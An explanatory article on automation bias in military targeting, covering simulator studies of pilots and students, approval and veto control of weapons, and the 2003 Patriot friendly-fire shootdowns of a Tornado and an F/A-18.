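# Automation bias and rubber-stamping in decisions to use lethal force

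## What automation bias is and where a human approves an attack

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other available evidence justify. Researchers have documented it among airline pilots, radiologists and missile crews. It matters in war because armed forces now use software to find and rank targets, and they often answer objections by saying that a person must approve every attack the software recommends. The value of that approval depends on whether the person rejects wrong recommendations and accepts right ones.

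### From detection to weapon release

The sequence is easiest to follow in air defence. A radar detects an object, and software joins the successive echoes into a track, which an operator sees as a moving symbol on a screen. The track must then be classified as friend, unknown or hostile, based on the object's position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an IFF query (identification friend or foe, the coded radio signals by which aircraft identify themselves). A hostile track is given a priority, and a missile is fired at the object.

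The US Army's Patriot batteries and the US Navy's Aegis warships both work this way, and both let a crew choose how much of the sequence to hand over. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the settings of the two systems, which are nearly the same. On Patriot they are these:

| Setting | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Shows the track and its data | Weighs the evidence and assigns an identity |
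| Automatic identification | Assigns the identity | Receives a track that already has a label |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Identifies and ranks the threats | Gives the order to fire |
| Automatic engagement | Identifies the threat and fires | Can halt the engagement |

Semi-automatic engagement is a form of approval control, in which nothing fires until a person consents, while automatic engagement is veto control, in which the machine fires unless a person stops it. Much of the literature uses the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" instead. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, a person is in the loop when the machine cannot make the decision without human input. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them.

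An operator who does nothing, whether from distraction or doubt, prevents the shot under approval control but permits it under veto control. That is one reason to prefer approval where there is time for it. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, recommends "management by consent" over "management by exception" because consent keeps the operator actively engaged, but it makes an exception for situations with almost no time to respond. Operators can still consent to a mistaken attack. In some of the Patriot accidents of 2003, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track.

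Sometimes the person neither approves nor vetoes the individual shot. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* says that an Aegis commander chooses among preset programs, called doctrines, and the ship's system carries out the chosen one without the commander approving every intercept. The commander therefore makes the judgment before the system detects a target, and during the engagement the crew may do little more than receive information. They may not even receive that. One Aegis doctrine removes from the display any track that meets preset criteria for a false return, such as weather clutter, so the crew cannot veto a decision about that track.

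Attacks on ground targets take longer and involve more people. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several published doctrines into a cycle of four phases. Commanders set the goals; staff identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack; a unit carries out the mission; and analysts assess its effect. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. It can be used at nearly any point in this cycle. It may propose a man as a target because his movements resemble those of people already under suspicion. Later, it may suggest a munition or estimate the harm to civilians.

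An officer who approves a strike may be relying on several earlier machine outputs, each of which has narrowed what the officer sees. Blanchard and Bruun note that software that ranks targets shapes which possible targets the user looks at. They contrast such decision-support systems with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the attack follows directly, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The safety advantage of decision-support systems therefore depends entirely on that person's readiness to disbelieve the output. Blanchard and Bruun doubt that a fixed line between the two categories is very useful, because a Patriot battery can be either kind of system depending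 on its mode.

Others doubt that the end of the targeting chain is a good place for a human check. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* calls late human overrides the least trustworthy way to fix a targeting system's errors, because they come when time is shortest and uncertainty is widespread. The paper infers this from the conditions of combat and does not measure it, but those conditions are real.

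Official policy concentrates on the operator's role. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) governs both semi-autonomous and autonomous functions. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), its categories rest mainly on what the operator does in selecting and engaging targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely mix these categories up. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Defining Autonomy* that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. CSIS would go further and treat the software that selects targets as part of the weapon.

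Allies word the requirement differently. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. Neither phrase specifies how long a person must look at a target or what evidence they must examine. The machine's role in the earlier steps is growing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that allows for more use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents that Bloomberg saw and Amoussou (2026) summarises in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) announces a revision of that service's targeting doctrine, which also adds requirements on reducing civilian harm.

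### Two kinds of error, and two kinds of misplaced trust

An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong recommendation. Suppose targeting software labels a pickup truck as a rocket carrier, and the operator approves the strike even though the live video shows a family loading furniture into the truck.

An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the software is meant to warn of civilians near the aim point but gives no warning, even though the video plainly shows a bus stopped beside the target building. The operator takes the lack of a warning as an all-clear and lets the strike go ahead.

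The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues based their 1998 definition of automation bias on these two errors, which they had studied among pilots in simulators. In their account, people use the machine's cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias shows in a particular decision. The related term "automation complacency" means monitoring a machine less closely over an hour or a shift when it is assumed to be working well.

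Researchers disagree about why people do this. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2026), Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx sort the research into two accounts. In one, people accept the machine's answer to save themselves the work of checking. In the other, they overtrust the machine, believing it to be more capable than it is. Experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues suggest that the two accounts apply under different conditions. When contrary information was easy to get, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted who would go along with a wrong recommendation. When it took effort to find, attention and effort mattered more than belief. Both conditions occur in targeting. An operator may have the video and the machine's label on the same screen, or may have to telephone another unit to learn whether a building is still a barracks.

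In a review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that automation bias tends to be stronger when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. A list of nominated targets is closer to a recommendation.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output when they should have followed it. In experiments published by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even though it outperformed human judgment. Researchers have since looked for the same reaction among soldiers. Algorithm aversion can also kill, and Kahn and colleagues interpret the USS *Vincennes*'s destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as a case of bias against the machine, whose data on the aircraft were correct.

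Calibrated trust lies between the two. It means relying on a machine in proportion to how often it is right in the situation at hand. The situation matters because accuracy can vary widely. An image classifier might be right 95 times in 100 over open desert but only 60 times in 100 over a crowded town. An operator who relies on it equally in both places cannot be well calibrated in both, whatever its advertised average accuracy.

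Calibrated trust can also mean not intervening. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 fighter pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. They do this because the flight computer sets the climb more safely than even elite pilots do, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The example shows that deference can be right, but not that it is right in targeting. A catapult launch is the same narrow task repeated thousands of times, and everyone on deck sees immediately whether it worked. Identifying a person as a combatant is not a uniform task, and whether the identification was correct is not immediately clear.

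Trust in automation is also easily distorted. In a study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, the researchers told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as the participants had. Explaining why the aid might err still increased their trust in it.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when an operator follows a machine without looking at the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when the operator looks at that evidence and follows the machine anyway. In the pickup truck example, an operator who approves without looking at the video shows the weak form. An operator who sees the furniture, thinks "that looks like a family", and approves because the software has labelled the truck a rocket carrier shows the strong form.

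The paper describes weak bias as a moral fault of negligence, a failure to take the care that the situation demands. Strong bias is a different fault, deference, in which the operator has enough information to make a judgment, and may even have made one, but treats the machine's output as the higher authority. Showing an operator the contrary evidence should help against weak bias, but it does nothing by itself against strong bias, because that operator has already seen the evidence.

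Jovchevski and colleagues cite, as evidence for the weak form of automation bias, an experiment by David Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the software raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students checked less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

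The strong form is harder to identify. Emely Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own estimate for the AI's. This improved the answer 29 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38, about 7% of the assisted estimates, as automation bias. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it made them larger.

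Counting this way can overstate bias, because someone who follows an aid that is right more often than they are will still sometimes abandon a correct answer. But the near-even split still counts against the pathologists. If they had been deferring wisely, the improvements should have clearly outnumbered the spoiled answers.

Jovchevski and colleagues consider a related objection, that an expert who is unsure of their own view may be rational to defer. They reply that the expert's confidence doesn't matter, because calibration is about whether reliance on the machine matches what it can do. In their example, a loan officer knows that a credit-scoring system has too little data on gig workers, but still accepts its high-risk label for a gig worker because it has usually been right before. The charge of bias is stronger when, as here, the person knows of a specific weakness that applies to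 the case.

Better evidence comes from a trust game that Artur Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024. Players judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate, and some then received advice labelled "AI". Among players who had judged their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when the AI advice favoured it. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. The stakes were far from life and death, but some players abandoned their own judgment to follow the AI advice.

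Both forms presuppose that the contrary evidence was available to the person. Jovchevski and colleagues count only information that someone with the right expertise could recognise as contradictory by making a proper effort. They exclude evidence that exists somewhere in the system but that the workload or screen design makes inaccessible in practice. Press reports alleged that officers using Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected militants in Gaza, had only seconds per target and no means of checking. On the paper's account, deaths that result from such conditions are due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias, and the fault lies with whoever arranged the work rather than with the officer's thinking.

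### Rubber-stamping and the approval rate

Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations through a review that cannot, or does not, separate right ones from wrong ones. The reviewer may lack the time or information to do so, or may have both and defer anyway, whether out of bias or for self-protection. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom thought little of software that predicts reoffending but liked to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. People in that position do not overtrust the software, but they still accept its answer.

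The approval rate alone can't show whether officers are rubber-stamping. If the software is wrong only once in a hundred times, a reviewer who catches every error will still approve 99% of its proposals. A lower rate doesn't prove that officers are checking carefully either, as a small calculation shows.

Three hypothetical reviewers each check the same 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong. Reviewer A approves everything. Reviewer B rejects 60 of the wrong recommendations and 45 of the right ones. Reviewer C rejects one in ten at random, which on average removes 10 wrong recommendations and 90 right ones.

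| Reviewer | Approved | Approval rate | Wrong among the approved | Share of approved attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| B | 895 | 89.5% | 40 | about 4.5% |
| C | 900 | 90% | 90 | 10% |

B and C have almost the same approval rate, but B cuts the number of wrong attacks from 100 to 40, while C leaves the share of attacks that are wrong exactly the same as in A. C's review produces rejections, paperwork and an impression of independence, but it does not separate wrong attacks from right ones. It prevents ten wrong attacks only by reducing the total number of attacks, and rejecting attacks at random or setting a quota would have the same effect.

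The reviewers differ in how often they reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones. B rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones (45 of 900). C rejects 10% of each, and A rejects none. A review filters out errors to some extent when the reviewer rejects wrong recommendations at a higher rate than right ones, and it is a rubber stamp when the two rates are equal, however high they are.

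To calculate those rates, investigators have to find out afterwards which recommendations were wrong, among both the rejected and the approved. Suppose they examine only the attacks that B approved and find that 4.5% were mistaken. They cannot tell whether B caught most of the machine's errors or the machine made few. They would need to check the 105 cases that B rejected, but no attack took place in those, and an armed force has little reason to investigate them. The approved cases are also hard to check, because confirming that the bomb destroyed the building does not establish who was inside.

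## The first simulator experiments: airline cockpits and cruise missile retargeting

Psychologists first measured automation bias in flight simulators. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that named the wrong engine. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount, 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the engine that was not on fire, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. Some pilots therefore made this mistake even without a computer's advice. Mosier and the social psychologist Linda Skitka spent much of the decade finding out how many errors the automation itself caused.

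### Students with a fallible aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the team's main experiment, which they published in 1999. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do, while the other half had only the map and the gauges.

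Across 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed prompt six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could make both kinds of error and told them that the map and gauges were always right. A student could therefore avoid every error by checking the map and gauges, which were on the same screen.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
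|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row matters most for errors of omission. Both groups faced the same six events, so ordinary inattention can't explain why one group missed 41% of them and the other 3%. All but one of the aided students also made at least one error of commission by following a wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that these students almost always followed incorrect directives. That overstates the result, since on average they followed about two in three.

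The students still did better overall with the aid than without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the others. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious each kind of error is. The experiment counted a missed map marker and an unnecessary button press equally, but an air-defence crew can't treat a slow identification and a missile fired at an airliner as equivalent.

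Afterwards, the students estimated the aid's reliability at just over 81%, when the true figure was 94%. They followed its mistakes even though they underrated it, which counts against the view that automation bias comes from thinking too highly of machines. Still, students who gave the aid more credit for making them accurate also followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59).

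Skitka used a written scenario to try to determine whether participants had seen the contradicting gauge and discounted it or had never looked at it. Seventy students imagined flying a damaged aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. The experimenters told them how reliable each source was, varied those figures, and asked them 18 times which engine to shut down. The students mostly went with the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), their average was 0.01, although some individuals consistently leaned toward one source.

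Skitka concluded that people make errors of commission mainly because they fail to check, which is the weak form of automation bias. But a question that states both reliabilities as percentages gives people much of what an operator would have to work out. Later experiments found a more complicated pattern. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Their results suggest that some people made the same error because they checked incompletely, some because they saw the contradicting information and discounted it, and some because they called it up on the screen without taking it in. A log showing that an operator opened the right window would not reveal the third problem.

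Skitka's team also tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind, even though both members were responsible for monitoring. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no measurable effect, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omissions.

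### Airline pilots and the false engine fire

Students working for course credit may not have cared much about the task, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998). The pilots flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the simulated flights, which ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco on displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. During preparation, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators that could confirm a fire.

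Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the rule but did not apply it, so the shutdown is hard to defend as sensible caution, even though ignoring a real fire could be worse than losing a healthy engine.

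When they explained their decisions, pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. After a mistaken attack, an operator may sincerely report seeing confirming evidence that was never on the screen, so investigators need a recording of the display as well as the operator's testimony.

Jovchevski and colleagues report that the more experienced pilots were more likely to make errors of omission. Making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, though those who felt accountable checked more.

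### Redirecting cruise missiles

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, studied the same question with a weapon. The US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike, and wanted some of them to circle until a new target appeared, such as an anti-aircraft launcher that reveals its position when it starts transmitting. A controller would then have to pick a missile to divert, often within minutes.

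Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, broke this task into steps and asked how much of each to give to the computer. They used a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had proposed in 1978:

- At level 1 the computer offers no help.
- At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one.
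- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is approval control.
- At level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, which is veto control.
- At levels 7 to 9 it acts by itself and tells the person less and less, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

Cummings and Guerlain had the computer find the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, because that search is laborious and has definite answers. Choosing the best of those missiles is harder to automate, because the controller may have information that the algorithm lacks. For example, an intelligence agency may have warned that another target will probably appear soon, in which case it may be better to hold back the missile that looks best now.

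To test whether recommendations would help with this choice, they trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half and gave them a printed table of missiles and targets. Each cell showed whether a missile could reach a target and how long remained to decide. The students circled their answers while classmates timed them with stopwatches. Each student did one trial with the plain table and one with shaded circles that ranked the candidate missiles by how well they fitted the new target. Cummings and Guerlain call these conditions levels 1 and 2, though a ranked shortlist looks closer to level 3 or 4. For half the students, the trial with recommendations included intelligence that the algorithm could not use and that made its recommendation wrong.

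The students decided significantly faster with recommendations. They were not measurably slower when the recommendation was wrong, even though the intelligence conflicted with it. Recommendations did not significantly change overall accuracy (p = 0.222), but students who received a wrong one gave more wrong answers than those who received a right one (p = 0.024).

That second result is weaker than it looks. Cummings and Guerlain used McNemar's test, which is meant for paired observations, but each student saw only one recommendation, either right or wrong. The students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, and some might have made a mistake because of it even without a recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain write that the test does not establish cause and effect. They nevertheless removed recommendations from the next prototype, which would show every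 feasible missile and leave the choice to the controller. That was a reasonable precaution for a new weapon with no experienced users, although it made decisions slower.

Manzey and colleagues review two other experiments that compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave pilots an aid for handling ice that forms on the aircraft in flight. Pilots with the aid made better decisions than pilots without it when its advice was accurate, but worse ones when the advice was inaccurate. Inaccurate advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing. Ericka Rovira and colleagues found much the same pattern in simulated command-and-control decisions, where accuracy fell most when the aid gave one specific recommendation and it was wrong.

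The evidence on levels of automation is mixed. In an experiment by Bernd Lorenz and colleagues, people whose aid would act unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses than people who had to carry out its advice themselves. This seems to favour veto control, but time pressure differed between the groups because the veto condition gave people a fixed interval in which to check. Manzey and colleagues found automation bias at every level they tested, with no clear dependence on the level.

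### Why an accurate machine can make people worse at catching its errors

People consistently made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), *Automation bias and verification complexity*, first published online in 2016. This account of the review comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), *What is Human in Judgment?*

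Part of the explanation is that the more reliable the software is, the longer an operator must check to find an error. Suppose that checking a recommendation takes 30 seconds and always exposes a mistake. If the software is wrong once in 10 recommendations, an operator finds an error for every five minutes of checking. If it is wrong once in 1,000, finding each error takes more than eight hours, nearly all of it spent confirming that the software was right. An operator under pressure will spend that time on other tasks.

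When failures are rare, people also get little practice at spotting them. An operator who has never seen the software fail may not know what a failure looks like or which evidence would reveal it. In two studies by Elin Bahner and colleagues, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. People who had never experienced the aid failing tended more strongly to accept diagnoses without checking them properly. This finding later prompted interest in training with deliberate failures. Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure affected users more strongly than a run of correct outputs.

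More accurate software can lead to fewer wrong attacks even if its operators catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and its operators catch 60, while a better system makes 10 and its operators catch one. The first system leads to 40 wrong attacks and the second to 9. But almost all of the second system's safety comes from the software and very little from human approval. If the fighting then moves from desert to city and the software starts making 100 mistakes in 1,000, operators who still catch a tenth will let 90 through.

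Lyell and Coiera report a comparison between steady high accuracy and fluctuating accuracy, but the two conditions differ both in how often the machine fails and in how predictable it is. This leaves it partly unclear why people keep checking when accuracy fluctuates. They may do so because they encounter more errors, or because they cannot form a fixed opinion of the machine.

### From the simulator to the weapons crew

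The study of pilots is the best reason to expect the same errors among weapons operators. Its participants were professionals who worked with familiar kinds of display and knew what a proper check involved, so a missile crew that knows the correct procedure may still act on a false alert. Aids also improved performance when they were right and worsened it when they were wrong in several different tasks. Automation bias does not require multitasking either. Lyell and Coiera found it in single tasks, mostly diagnostic ones in which the answer was hard to verify.

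Laboratory error rates, such as the 65% of wrong recommendations that Skitka's students followed, should not be used to predict how often a real crew will make the same mistake. The students had little training and faced no consequences for errors. They also had gauges that were always right, which weapons operators do not have. When the video is blurred and the radio report is third-hand, trusting the machine over them may be sensible, so it is much harder to say which decisions were biased.

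Much of the wider literature has similar limits. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that earlier experiments tended to use fairly small American samples and rarely concerned military uses.

How old the machines are is probably a smaller problem. The aids of the 1990s displayed short messages, while a current language model can generate a fluent justification for a wrong answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used such a model for diagnosis.

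Cummings's experiment comes closest to a military task, but the students in it only decided which missile to send at a target someone else had already chosen. A student who circled the wrong answer would have misused an expensive weapon. The experiment did not test whether people would notice that the target itself was a mistake.

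## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in the spring of 2003, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A US Air Force F-16 also fired on a Patriot radar. The US Army's board of inquiry and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote classified reports. Much of the public account therefore comes from official summaries and from John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist whose team read the inquiry files.

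### What a Patriot crew sees

A Patriot battery's computer classifies a track by comparing its flight path and other data, including any IFF reply, with stored criteria for particular kinds of aircraft and missile. The crew, two people in a van, then sees a symbol for the assigned class. One class is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. When that symbol moves toward the battery, the crew has reason to think it is under attack. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

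The crew can run Patriot in semi-automatic mode, which gives them approval control, or in automatic mode, which gives them veto control. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement once it has begun. Engineers had adapted this mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and tracks are easier to misidentify.

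When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left operators too little time to work through an engagement themselves. According to Hawley, Patriot's apparent success against the Scuds then made the Army complacent about the automation.

In 2003 the Patriot batteries were again assigned to stop ballistic missiles, according to the summary report by the Defense Science Board (2005). They had no general air-defence role but could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. American crews made 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the crews shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties.

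Both figures are correct, and the gap between them explains much of the crews' difficulty. Even if a computer almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile, a large share of its missile alarms can be false when friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Operators needed to know how often a missile symbol meant a real missile. Nine times in eleven is probably an overestimate, because crews also saw false missile tracks that they did not fire at.

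### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March. As it began to descend, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, received no answer and fired.

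The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were too loose. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's IFF equipment had also failed. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery's crew could not use a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because their equipment did not have the codes. The codes might not have saved this aircraft, though, since a power failure might have disabled that mode too.

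The crew also lacked a good view of the surrounding air traffic. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the air traffic would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Cove's analysis for the Australian Army also concludes that better information would have made a manual override more likely.

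The sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British summary gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, gives less than 10 seconds. The figures may cover different stages of the engagement, but neither document explains the basis for its figure. With a minute, the crew might have had time for a radio call through the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds they could have done little more than glance at the screen.

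The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. The symbol, the flight path and the lack of an IFF reply all suggested a missile, and the crew had no access to the information that might have contradicted them. Their decision is hard to call automation bias under the definition that Jovchevski and colleagues use, which requires accessible contrary evidence. The stronger criticism is that the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and gave them too little practice at recognising false alarms.

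The American and British findings differ in emphasis. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the Patriot crew had fired within the rules and without negligence. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told the British Parliament that there was no single cause. Besides the transponder, the British board listed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training, communications and the route that planners had given the aircraft.

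The British explanation is more convincing. Transponders sometimes fail, and the coalition had procedures for aircrews who knew theirs had failed. This failure became fatal because the computer treated the lack of a reply as evidence of a missile, and the Patriot crew had no good way to check the identification.

### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody, according to a Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

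The public accounts do not make clear whether the Patriot computer had misclassified the F-16 or whether the crew was about to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the lock as preparation for a launch. It also quotes Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon test director, who thought the pilot might have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one. The Defense Science Board likewise describes the pilot's target as a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". None of these accounts states how long the pilot had to decide, or whether the battery had sent an IFF query.

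Other pilots had already stopped trusting Patriot. According to Benjamin Lambeth's history of the war, cited in a Trench Art article about the clash, several pilots had to manoeuvre violently and call controllers to make Patriot crews break a radar lock. One F-16 pilot was openly pleased that the battery had lost its radar.

This case is weak evidence about automation bias among Patriot crews because the battery launched nothing. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, still includes it when he calculates that friendly fire made up 25% of Patriot's 12 engagements. The incident is better evidence of how poorly the American forces could identify one another, since the pilot and the missile crew were both relying on radar signals that did not show whether the other was friendly.

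### The F/A-18

In his last e-mail home, Lieutenant Nathan White, the Navy pilot who died on 2 April, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003). By then, commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by having Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The computer could remain in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

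The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. White and another pilot were flying back to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post. The command post also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery and the unit it was protecting. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles.

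Hawley gives a different account of that order. He writes that the battalion's tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement, said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to return to ready fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. If Hawley is right, the precaution had given the director a way to approve or withhold fire, but the director did not realise that the order gave approval. This error is different from trusting the computer's label too much, although the crews had plainly accepted the label as well.

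The accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command's summary says that operators mistook an aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference had created a false track. The Patriot interceptor's own seeker found no missile and detected the F/A-18 instead. Ding's explanation of the interference makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks, which operators called "ghost tracks".

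The interference also weakens the apparent confirmation from the second battery. Suppose each of two radars shows a false missile once in 1,000 observations. If the errors are independent, both radars will show one at the same time only once in a million observations, so a second report is strong evidence. If the same interference always causes the error on both radars, they will show one together once in 1,000 observations, and the second report adds nothing. The crews treated the reports as separate evidence when the batteries' errors may have had a common cause.

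Some people in the theatre already knew about false tracks. In the television investigation *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic technical problems had contributed to White's death. In an interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Riggs recalled being in a Patriot command post where the operators were staring at their screens when a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Some of the false tracks corresponded to friendly aircraft and others to nothing, and crews could not reliably depend on a contractor's warning to catch them.

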